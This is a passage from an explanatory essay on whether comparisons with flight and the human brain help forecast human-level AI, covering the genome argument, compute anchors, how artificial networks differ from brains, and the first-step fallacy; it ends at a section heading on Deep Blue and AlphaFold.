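Samuel Langley, a rival of the Wrights, had a much better engine. It produced 52 horsepower and weighed about 94 kilograms, or roughly 410 watts per kilogram, nearly four times the Wrights' figure. His aircraft fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo's claim about the decade still holds, since somebody did fly once engines were good enough, but Langley's failure shows that a powerful engine was not enough without a good design.

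Kokotajlo accepts that, and says Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown with an engine 100 times as powerful. He argues that finding some workable design gets easier as the key variable improves, because a craft with power to spare can be inefficient. He thinks the same is true of neural networks as they get more units and training. His own illustration was wrong, however. He described a U-shaped craft with a rotor at each tip and a low centre of gravity, but a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft. In a later note on *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he still endorsed the essay but said the embarrassment had made him take more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights.

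### A test for objections

Kokotajlo doesn't dismiss every objection based on the brain. He says that a sound one has to show two things about the feature it relies on:

- advanced AI probably needs the feature
- engineers probably won't work out how to supply it soon after they can build networks as large as a brain and train them for the equivalent of a human lifetime

The brain's energy efficiency does not show that intelligence is hard to engineer. The brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a large AI system, but birds are also far more energy-efficient than aeroplanes. Aeroplanes can fly without matching that efficiency because airlines can buy more fuel, while a bird that used energy so inefficiently would soon starve.

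The complexity of single neurons doesn't easily show that intelligence is hard to engineer either. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of several layers to imitate one cortical neuron, but an engineer can use many simple units in place of one complicated one. A critic would have to show that the extra units would need too much computation, or that they can't learn to do the same job. A critic who cites neuromodulation would have to explain what it contributes to intelligence and why a program couldn't achieve the same effect in another way. Kokotajlo thinks there is a decent case that data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, is important to intelligence and hard to achieve in a program, though he isn't persuaded by it.

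The test is a good response to a bare list of mysteries, but it doesn't support a forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon. If nobody knows whether AI needs something like neuromodulation, a forecaster should allow for a wider range of dates. Kokotajlo agreed when a reader raised this point. The reader's example was Leonardo, who probably understood bird flight better than almost anyone of his time and was still about four centuries too early. AI researchers today could be in the Wrights' position or in Leonardo's, and the result of Kokotajlo's test would not show which.

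### How far the comparison with flight holds

Nuclear fusion seems to support the opposite conclusion. The Sun proves that fusion works, and physicists have known for decades that it takes heat, pressure and control of the hot gas, called plasma. Experimental reactors have run far hotter than the Sun's centre, which is about 15 million degrees. Yet after more than 70 years of research, nobody sells electricity from fusion. Anyone who expected fusion power once reactors matched the Sun's temperature would have been decades too early.

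Fusion is an imperfect parallel for AI, because the Sun's design is simple and engineers aren't struggling to copy something intricate. The Sun's centre also releases only a few hundred watts per cubic metre, so a small, perfect copy would be useless as a power station, and engineers have to do much better than nature. But fusion still shows how badly a forecast can go wrong if it is based on the wrong variable. Kokotajlo takes the key variables for AI to be the size of the network and the length of its training, but he doesn't defend that choice in his essay.

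Brute force may also hardly help with some problems. Living cells prove that microscopic machines can copy themselves, but an engineer with a printer that could place every atom exactly would still have to know where the atoms should go. AI researchers have an advantage because they can test programs on a computer and automate much of the trial and error. How much this helps depends on how many designs they would have to try. A thousand attempts could settle a few remaining details, but would probably be useless to someone with no idea what to build.

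Another objection is that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once. This could mean that intelligence is much harder to produce. One answer is that many of its ingredients, such as memory, imitation and fast learning, occur in distantly related animals. However, these animals may have inherited some of those abilities from a common ancestor, so it is hard to count how many times each ability evolved.

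Mind Matters (2025), a news site run by an institute that promotes intelligent design, reports that studies published in *Science* in February 2025 suggest birds and mammals evolved the circuits for intelligence independently, and that these circuits are surprisingly similar. If so, evolution can reach some kind of intelligence more easily than the human case alone suggests. But the similarity could also mean that few designs work well, which would count slightly against the idea that engineers can succeed with almost any design.

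How often something evolved is a poor guide to how hard it is to build. No animal moves on wheels and axles, but people were making them more than 5,000 years ago.

A more serious difference is that success in flight was easy to recognise. The Wrights could measure each flight in metres and seconds, whereas general intelligence has no such measure. People may therefore disagree about whether a milestone correctly predicted human-level AI, even after seeing the result. The goals also differ in breadth. An aeroplane can fly without being able to perch on a branch, heal a damaged wing or lay eggs, but an AI that can't learn unfamiliar tasks lacks part of general intelligence.

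### The argument from the genome

Kurzweil's case that the brain is simpler than it looks relies partly on the size of the human genome. DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters, so each letter takes 2 bits to record. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters, counting each base pair once:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 ÷ 8 ≈ 775 million bytes

Kurzweil puts the information in the human genome at about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million after the repetitive parts are compressed. In the version of his argument that PZ Myers attacked in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* in 2010, about half of that describes the brain, which comes to 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes Kurzweil's conclusion that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears".

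It is doubtful that compression could reduce the genome to 50 million bytes. Programs that preserve every letter typically shrink it by only about a fifth, because they detect few patterns in most of it. But comparisons between species lead to a similar number. They suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of human DNA, which would be about 78 million bytes. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil put the useful information at only 23 million bytes. The argument would be much the same with any of these numbers.

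Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, objected that the genome does not contain the brain's design. It contains molecular tools and rules for when cells use them, and the brain takes shape through countless interactions between cells as an embryo develops. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would get about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's program. Biologists learned what RHEB does by changing one protein and measuring the effect on others, and could not have worked it out from its sequence. Myers also listed protein folding as an unsolved problem. AI programs have since become good at predicting a protein's folded shape, but biologists can't work out everything a protein does in a cell from its shape alone.

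Kurzweil replied that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment, and that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. Myers answered in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that a small seed can start a process that keeps adding information, so the seed's size doesn't limit the complexity of the result. He gave the example of a processor, whose transistor count doesn't reveal how much software people will write for it.

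Each of them is partly right. If "information" means the length of the shortest complete description, then roughly:

information in an adult brain ≤ genome + cell machinery and physical laws + experience + chance

Kurzweil is right that interactions between molecules don't add information in this sense if the genome and the laws of physics fully determine them. Similarly, a short program can draw an endlessly detailed pattern and still describe it completely. But experience and chance do add information, and the genome can't be read without a cell that already works.

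The amount they add is probably enormous. Picking out one of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of the neuron at the receiving end of each of the 170 trillion synapses would take

1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 36 ÷ 8 ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about 15 million times Kurzweil's 50 million bytes. A more efficient list would be shorter, because many connections follow predictable patterns, but Kurzweil himself estimated that the brain's connections contain a million times as much information as the genome. His explanation was that the genome specifies processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves.

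It is still unclear whether the design can be separated from what the brain learns. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post that sides mostly with Myers, argues that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to develop properly, and depth perception needs both eyes. Kurzweil had also pointed out that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. The post replies that the copies are not identical, because each has its own connections to the rest of the brain and body.

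These objections are decisive for anyone who wants to emulate a particular brain, because that requires the information in the adult brain, and the genome supplies very little of it. They matter less to someone building an AI from scratch, who can also start with a small design and have it learn the rest from experience. A few hundred lines of code can define and train a language model, though they depend on large software libraries, much as a genome depends on a cell. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 billion bytes at two bytes each, and nearly all of that comes from training.

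A short design can still be very hard to find. Twenty-five million bytes is 200 million bits, so there are 2^200,000,000 possible programs of that length, and knowing the genome's size doesn't help us choose the right one. The genome argument is a good answer to people who think a machine able to learn like a child would need trillions of lines of code, but it gives no reason to expect such a machine by a particular date.

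Engineers sometimes find a good design without help from biology. Within a few years of the 2010 blog post, trained neural networks had made speech recognition far more accurate, with no comparable advance in the neuroscience of hearing. The post had given speech recognition as an example of a technology in which each improvement had become harder than the last, which was a fair description at the time.

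### The brain as a yardstick

Some forecasters use the brain to estimate how much computing AI will need, without proposing to copy how it works. The most detailed attempt is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra drafted for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then how soon better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make that affordable. Biology gave her several possible answers to the first question, including:

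- the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP
- the computation needed to train a network that runs at about the brain's speed, judging by how much data artificial networks usually need
- the same for a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes
- the computation that all animals' nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP

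Cotra weighted these and other possibilities and arrived at a median date of around 2050. She gave the lifetime figure only 5% of the weight, which Kokotajlo thought was too little. As a rough starting point, he spread the probability evenly over the 17 powers of ten between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹, which gives each one about 6%. A reader objected that the chance of succeeding by rerunning evolution belongs near 10⁴¹ and shouldn't make smaller amounts of computation look more likely.

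Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the use of biology to forecast AI timelines in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works" (December 2021). He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that equal amounts of it give no reason to expect equal ability. Brains also use about 20 watts, but nobody should have expected human-level AI as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. A new algorithm could greatly reduce the computation that AI needs, and biology gives no way to predict when someone will invent one.

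The comparison with watts is a little unfair, because what a network can learn depends much more closely on the amount of computation used in training than on the power supply. But Yudkowsky is right that an anchor can't give a date by itself. It works better as a rough bound. If 10⁴¹ FLOP were enough to rerun evolution, for example, human-level AI should not need much more than that, and it might need vastly less. According to a reply in the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Open Philanthropy's own reports also disagreed, with the biological anchors report's median about 30 years away, another's significantly later and a third's significantly sooner.

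### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime figure is easy to check from Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so

10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

According to published estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10²⁶. By this measure, GPT-4 used about 20 human lifetimes of computation and Grok 4 about 500. At its full speed for ordinary arithmetic, xAI's Colossus cluster could do one lifetime of computation in less than two days.

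Passing this mark does test the claim that a lifetime's computation is enough for human-level AI with whatever methods are in use. That claim was false in 2023, because GPT-4 was not a human-level general intelligence. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about right for the brain, passing the mark also makes it harder to blame the limitations of today's systems on a shortage of computing power. Kokotajlo's imaginary optimist makes a looser claim, that human-level AI should follow within a few years of the mark, once engineers have worked out the details. Human-level AI in the late 2020s would still fit that claim.

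This calculation does not test whether a better program could learn as much as a person does from 10²⁴ FLOP. Carlsmith's estimate assumed the right software, and nobody knows whether today's training methods are close to it. The calculation also leaves out what evolution contributed before birth. A child starts with a brain that natural selection has shaped, while the weights of a new network usually start as random numbers. The same total computation can also train either a large network that sees each example once or a small network that goes over its data many times.

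The result also depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. Carlsmith's method of counting signals gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At the top of that range, the sum becomes

10¹⁷ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

GPT-4 then falls short, with about a fifth of a lifetime, while Grok 4 has about five.

| Assumed speed of the brain | Computation in 30 years | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
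| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 2,000 lifetimes | 50,000 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 20 lifetimes | 500 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.2 lifetimes | 5 lifetimes |

If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, AI companies passed the milestone between 2023 and 2025, so the optimist's period of a few years has only just begun. If a machine had to match every step in the five-compartment emulation, at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a lifetime of computation would take about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 25 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

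## How do artificial networks differ from brains, and which differences matter?

Most of the differences between artificial networks and brains make the networks less efficient, and companies can compensate with more electricity, data and computing. Most networks stop learning when training ends, which is the difference most likely to limit what they can do. One large advantage of networks is that identical copies can pool what they learn. The activity inside trained networks can often predict brain activity, but recent studies suggest that this is weak evidence that the two work in the same way.

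### Units, feedback and timing

A cortical neuron does much more than a single artificial unit. In *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power*, Halilovic reports new evidence that each neuron can do several computations at once.

The connections differ too. In most of today's artificial networks, signals only pass forward, from the first layer to the last. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write that the brain has at least as many connections from higher areas of the cortex back to lower ones as it has going forward. They argue that AI developers make up for the missing feedback by stacking more layers, which wastes memory and energy. Language models do have one kind of feedback, since each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next.

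In *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, Tugsbayar et al. (2026) added feedback to otherwise identical networks. The feedback turned the units' responses up or down and changed how the networks combined sights and sounds. A network with wiring based on the human brain showed a flexible bias towards vision, much as people do. Feedback therefore affects behaviour, though a network without it might learn the same behaviour in another way.

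The exact timing of a neuron's spikes can also carry information, whereas a standard artificial unit produces a single number each time the network runs. Engineers can compensate for this by including the recent past in the input, as Beniaguev and colleagues did when they imitated neurons. But processors are much faster than neurons, carrying out billions of steps a second, while neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second.

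### How backpropagation works

A training program has to work out how much each weight contributed to an error, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. It is easy for a single unit, but in a deeper network an early weight affects the output only through later ones. The smallest example has two units in a row, with one weight each:

h = w₁x  and  y = w₂h

Suppose x is 2, w₁ is 0.4, w₂ is 0.5 and the right answer is 1. Then h is 0.8, the output y is 0.4 and the squared error is 0.36. Backpropagation starts from the output and works backwards, calculating how fast the error changes with each quantity:

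- with y: 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2
- with w₂: −1.2 × h = −0.96
- with h: −1.2 × w₂ = −0.6
- with w₁: −0.6 × x = −1.2

With a step size of 0.1, w₁ rises to 0.52 and w₂ to 0.596. The output is now 0.62 and the squared error is 0.14. In a large network, one backward pass like this gives the rate for every weight and takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the output.

It is hard to see how a brain could do the same. To adjust w₁, the program uses the value of w₂, which belongs to a different unit. If w₂ were −0.5, w₁ would have to fall instead of rise. No known mechanism carries the strength of later synapses back to an earlier one, and spikes normally travel along a fibre in only one direction. The brain would need a second set of connections to carry errors back, and their strengths would have to match those of the first set. *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025) calls this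 the weight transport problem and points out that no known biological mechanism could guarantee such a match.

### What the brain might do instead

The feedback connections may not have to match the forward ones exactly. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random connections, and their networks still learned simple tasks because the forward weights gradually aligned with the random ones. Later researchers found that the method did poorly on harder image tasks. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes a rule that uses random fluctuations in the activity of artificial neurons to reveal mismatched connections, so that distant synapses can come to match without a direct signal between them.

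A group at MIT went further by letting the network build the machinery that adjusts its connections. Michalowski (2026) reports in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* that randomly connected units, given a few simple rules, reorganised themselves into a network that could learn from data. Qianli Liao, one of the researchers, argues that this is a better test of whether a learning method is biologically plausible, because the brain has no outside designer. But all of these are artificial networks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that no biologically plausible rule yet matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware.

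The most direct evidence from living animals comes from *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Six mice watched a striped pattern and earned a reward by turning it to a target angle. The pattern rotated according to the difference in activity between two groups of four or five neurons, and the researchers decided how each neuron affected it. More activity in one group turned the pattern towards the target, while more activity in the other turned it away.

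In all six mice, the outer dendrites of the helpful neurons were relatively more active when the error was shrinking, and those of the unhelpful neurons when it was growing. If the brain simply broadcast one signal meaning "better" or "worse", both groups should have received the same signal. When the researchers switched on inhibitory neurons that quieten these dendrites, the dendritic signals disappeared and learning suffered.

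So individual neurons seem to receive signals suited to their own role in a task, as units do in backpropagation. Unlike in backpropagation, though, the signals followed the rate at which the error was changing rather than the error itself. Francioni and colleagues don't yet know where the signals come from, or how much they drive learning at the synapses rather than just helping the mouse in the moment.

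### Memory and learning after training

A language model has long-term memory in its weights and short-term memory in its context window, the text it can process at one time. The brain stores memories over many timescales. The hippocampus can record an event after one or a few exposures, while the cortex learns slowly from many events. Replay during sleep gradually transfers memories from the hippocampus to the cortex. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) reports a form of plasticity that works over several seconds, whereas spike-timing-dependent plasticity works over a fraction of a second.

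Companies normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), they update released models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network learned before. The two-weight network, whose output is w₁w₂x, is an extreme case because any change that alters its answer for a new input also alters its answer for the old one. Larger networks have enough weights to keep tasks separate, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that they do.

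A model with fixed weights can still learn a new rule from its context window, and developers can let it keep notes or search documents. Zador and colleagues call such methods workarounds because they don't change what the model knows in the long run. That may be too harsh, since notes can hold a lot of factual knowledge. They are probably less useful for skills that people learn through practice and can't easily describe, such as sensing that a machine is about to fail.

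A perfect short-term memory isn't always an advantage. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) describes an experiment with transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A human-like tendency to forget recent words helped them learn language from a child-sized amount of text, but made them worse at predicting how long people take to read. A human-like feature can therefore improve a network without making it more human in other ways.

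### How much data each one needs

Children hear or read far fewer words than language models do. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, put the figures at 10 million to 100 million words in early development and often 1 trillion to 10 trillion for a modern language model. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives about 100 million words by the age of 13, compared with about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. A token is a word or part of one, and averages about three-quarters of an English word, so

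15 × 10¹² × 0.75 ÷ 10⁸ ≈ 110,000

Getting through Llama 3's training text at the child's rate would take nearly 1.5 million years. The same paper puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures give five.

Word counts leave out everything else a child takes in. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that they can mislead for this reason, since people meet words in a rich context and language models see only text. Each human retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second. If a child is awake for 12 hours a day, both eyes together send this much in four years:

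2 × 10⁷ ÷ 8 × (4 × 365 × 12 × 3,600) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, at about 4 bytes each, come to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this measure a four-year-old has received more data than the model. However, much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind still become fluent speakers, so vision can't fully explain how children learn language from so few words.

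Evolution is another part of the explanation, because it gives a child's brain a head start over a network's random weights. The comparison is also unfair to the network because a large language model learns far more facts, and usually more languages, than any child, and it needs much of its training text to do so.

Researchers can test the gap by training small networks on what children hear. Feng and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, on about 2.8 million tokens of transcripts from recordings made in the homes of 20 English-speaking families. The model scored 67% on a grammar test and 50% on a test of basic knowledge about the world. Guessing would score 50% on either test. The network received fewer words than most young children hear and no information about what was happening around the speakers, so the result doesn't show how much a network could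 learn from a child's full experience.

### Power

An H100 processor can draw 700 watts, compared with the brain's 20, so a cluster of 100,000 needs about 70 million watts before cooling, as much as 3.5 million brains. Zador and colleagues put the electricity for training a leading language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours. A brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years, and

50,000,000 ÷ 5,300 ≈ 9,400

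so one training run uses as much energy as 9,400 brains over those 30 years.

This comparison leaves out the energy that evolution used, and the body, school and teachers that a brain depends on. It also leaves out how many people can use a trained model. Spread over 100 million users, the energy used in training comes to half a kilowatt-hour each, about what a brain uses in a day. Answering questions takes additional energy. A server with eight H100s draws as much power as 280 brains, but it can handle many conversations at once.

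Much of the brain's advantage in energy efficiency comes from its hardware. Computers use a lot of energy moving numbers between memory and processor, while synapses both store information and help compute with it. Also, only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment. Zador and colleagues recommend chips that work in a similar way, such as Intel's Loihi 2, which computes only when a spike arrives. Such chips could greatly reduce the energy AI uses, but they would not by themselves fix a bad learning method.

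### Costs and limits

The table sorts the differences by their likely effect on what engineers can build.

| Difference | Likely effect | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simpler units, without spikes | Cost | Many simple units can stand in for one neuron |
| Little internal feedback | Mostly cost | Extra layers and written-out reasoning replace some of it |
| Power | Cost | Companies can buy more electricity |
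| Learning rule | Unclear | Backpropagation scales well, but the brain's method may need fewer examples |
| Data | Cost or limit | It depends on whether enough data exist |
| Weights fixed after training | Possible limit | Notes may not replace learning through practice |

A network's need for more data is a limit, not just an expense, when nobody can supply the data. Nobody can collect a million cases of a disease that has affected 40 people, so a network has to rely on what it learned elsewhere or learn from very few examples. An expense can also become a limit if it grows beyond what anyone will pay.

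Fixed weights are the difference most likely to be a limit, because many jobs depend on experience that no training set contains. But a critic who uses them to support the complexity argument would have to show that engineers are unlikely to solve the problem soon.

### Why digital copies have an advantage

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to develop backpropagation, thinks machines have an important advantage over brains because identical copies of a digital network can share what they learn (*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, 2023). A digital program runs in exactly the same way on different machines, so thousands of copies can each train on different data, then average the resulting changes to their weights. Suppose two copies both have a weight of 0.50. If one copy's data would raise it by 0.04 and the other's would lower it by 0.01, both move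 to 0.515. Each copy then benefits from data that only the other was trained on.

Brains can't do this, because a synapse in one person's brain has no exact counterpart in another's, so people have to pass on knowledge through words and examples. Hinton says copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits each time, in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. The blogger alexiglad, in *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, puts human communication at 39 to 60 bits a second. At that rate, a trillion bits would take between 530 and 810 years.

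Hinton sees the brain's low power use as part of the same trade-off. Hardware that exploits the quirks of its own components can be very efficient, but what it has learned is useless on any other hardware and is lost when it breaks. He calls this mortal computation. Notes by justunsix on a 2025 talk, in *Frontiers of AI*, record Hinton's conclusion that digital computation is preferable if enough energy is available.

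Companies already rely on this advantage when they split training across thousands of processors, but the number of bits exaggerates it. Most of those trillion bits are tiny adjustments, and a single sentence can sometimes teach a person something that a network would need many examples to learn. Averaging also works best when the copies share their changes often. If two copies train separately for a long time, their weights can drift so far apart that the average is worse than either. Released models with fixed weights don't pool anything from their conversations until the company trains them again.

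Hinton concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and that it "may soon be much more intelligent than us". Pooling knowledge supports the first claim much better than the second, because a system can know more than any person and still reason badly about something new.

### Do trained networks come to resemble brains?

Researchers compare networks with brains by showing both the same pictures, videos or sentences. In one common method, representational similarity analysis, they check whether items that produce similar responses in a brain area, such as a dog and a cat but not a van, also do so in a layer of the network. They measure how much the responses to each pair of items differ, in the brain and in the network, and correlate the two sets of measurements. In another method, linear predictivity, they use a weighted sum of the activity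 of the network's units to predict activity at each point in the brain, then test the prediction on new items.

Brain scans are noisy, so even a perfect model could not score 1. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, which is the best score the data allow, and often divide a model's score by it. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) does this and reports the score of the layer that best matches the brain. Choosing the best of many layers can raise a score slightly by luck.

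Many vision networks now predict brain activity well. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. Networks with very different designs and training did about equally well. By linear predictivity, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

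Höfling and colleagues then applied a stricter test of whether the networks were as brain-like as a second brain. Each visual area has its own pattern of similarity to all the other areas, and these patterns are very stable from one person to another. Even the top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. Networks that had seemed equally brain-like also differed sharply on this test.

A network can score high on similarity to the brain while using different features. If most photographs of fish also show water, a network that detects water and a brain that recognises fish will group the pictures in much the same way. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) lists this problem among the published criticisms of similarity scores.

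Language models raise similar doubts. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained small language models to match scans of people responding to 627 sentences. The similarity score rose from 0.10 to 0.34, with a noise ceiling of 0.54. But when Rahbar shuffled the scans so they no longer matched their sentences, training still raised the score to as much as 0.31. This is partly because Rahbar had reduced the scans to 128 dimensions, and shuffled data of this kind score about 128 ÷ 627 ≈ 0.20 against the real data even without training. Matching the real scans also did not detectably improve the models' grammar.

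Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, reports an even more negative result. In all 146 comparisons, controls such as random features or features shifted in time could explain the apparent match. The same tests did detect similarities between repeated brain recordings, so they could produce a positive result. However, only 35 of 414 prediction scores were above zero, so there was little successful prediction for the controls to explain, and the study provides little evidence about cases where prediction works well. Jia also says the result is not a general verdict on language models.

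Both are single-author preprints, and the study by Höfling and colleagues is stronger evidence. It does not rule out real similarities, since training on natural images may well lead networks and brains to some of the same solutions. To show a shared mechanism, researchers would need to go beyond prediction, for example by disabling matching parts of a network and a brain and checking whether both fail in the same way.

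### Is the brain a computer?

In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* from his 2026 book, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that the brain is not literally a computer because nobody can program it. Programming a system requires someone who can change parts of it at will to reach a goal. Evolution doesn't do this, because the genome contains no list of synaptic strengths and natural selection acts on random changes without a goal. Learning doesn't do this either, because plasticity follows its own biological rules, so a cat, in Brette's example, can't "self-program" to play chess.

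Neuroscientists have known since the 1940s that a network of simple model neurons can carry out any logical function if someone chooses the right weights. Brette replies that this result depends on the person choosing the weights. A pile of transistors could also compute anything if someone wired it correctly, but that doesn't make the pile a computer. The modeller chooses to treat weights as fixed settings while activity changes, but in the brain synaptic strengths change too.

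One weakness in this argument is that people can follow instructions. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by following written rules. Brette could reply that reading instructions isn't the same as having one's synapses set at will, but his conclusion would then depend on a narrow definition of programming. He also treats whether the brain computes as a separate question.

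Even if Brette is right, it might still be possible to emulate the brain. Nobody can program the weather, but computers simulate it well enough to forecast rain. A machine might also be intelligent without working like a brain. His argument is a stronger objection to the assumption that brains and artificial networks are alike because both have "weights".

Zador and colleagues, whose report came out of a workshop of about 70 researchers and programme managers, look for principles that engineers can borrow from the brain. This approach doesn't require the brain to be a computer in Brette's sense. They propose networks with separate fast and slow memories, dopamine-like signals that control when and how much to learn, and a structured starting point instead of random weights. They think scaling alone is unlikely to close AI's gaps in learning, efficiency and handling the physical world.

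The history of AI partly supports Zador and colleagues. Convolutional networks, for years the best programs for recognising images, grew out of discoveries about the visual cortex. But the most successful ideas in AI have often been loose adaptations of ideas from neuroscience, and backpropagation became the standard way to train networks even though nobody has found it in a brain. Zador and colleagues make a good case that neuroscience is a useful source of ideas, but they don't show that it is the only one. They also accept that the current approach might keep improving for another 15 years.

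## Does superhuman skill at one task imply general intelligence?

Superhuman skill at one task is poor evidence of general intelligence. The best chess and Go programs can do nothing else, and a Go program far stronger than any professional can lose to an opponent that amateurs beat. Better evidence comes from training methods, which have worked in many domains, and from language models, in which a single network performs many tasks. Training a language model in one subject sometimes improves it in others, which is evidence of breadth but doesn't show that the broad ability will become superhuman.

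### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named the classic objection in the 1960s, when he accused AI optimists of a "first step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term, and his *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) argues that calling an early success a first step assumes that a successful last step exists. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the optimists' claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

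The early history of AI supports the objection that superhuman skill at one task does not imply general intelligence. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He also expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as people do in the "visible future". The chess prediction came true after 40 years, with a machine that could only play chess.

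Some first steps do lead to the goal, however. The Wright brothers' longest flight in 1903 covered about 260 metres, and by 1919 an aeroplane had crossed the Atlantic without stopping. Engineers did this by improving the same basic design, whereas no improvement in tree-climbing would get a monkey to the moon. An early success can therefore still count as evidence, but the objection shows that an optimist also has to give a reason to think the same method will keep working.

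### Why the inference is tempting

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, argues that people who infer general intelligence from skill at one task confuse performance with competence (Brooks, 2017). He points out that people constantly judge one another's general abilities from a single performance. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can presumably also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old baby could play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer either question. The inference works for people because the same brain learned all these things together, and it fails for a program that learned only to attach captions.

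Brooks's example is out of date, since current models that accept both images and text can answer such questions. But his distinction is still useful, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) considers it one of the parts of the essay most relevant to today's enthusiasm for AI.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, puts the first-step fallacy at the head of a list of four in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The fallacies are the beliefs that:

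- narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence
- what is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines
- a program has the human ability that its designers name it after
- intelligence is all in the brain, and has little to do with the body

The belief about difficulty explains why victories at board games impressed people so much. DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, called Go one of the most challenging domains. Mitchell replies that Go is challenging for people, and cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's example of charades, which children can play but which requires acting, language and an understanding of other minds. The names of tests can mislead in a similar way. By 2021, programs had outscored people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, and headlines announced that machines were better than people at answering questions.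 But the test covered only a limited version of that skill, and programs could do well on tests of this kind by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

Mitchell's examples also show how hard it is to recognise a fallacious first step at the time. She lists Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 as systems that people had called steps towards something greater. The methods behind Deep Blue and Watson did not lead to general programs, but GPT-3's successors, which extend its method, are much broader. The label "first-step fallacy" fitted all three systems equally well in 2021, so nobody could have used it to decide which of them to take seriously.

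### From Deep Blue to AlphaFold

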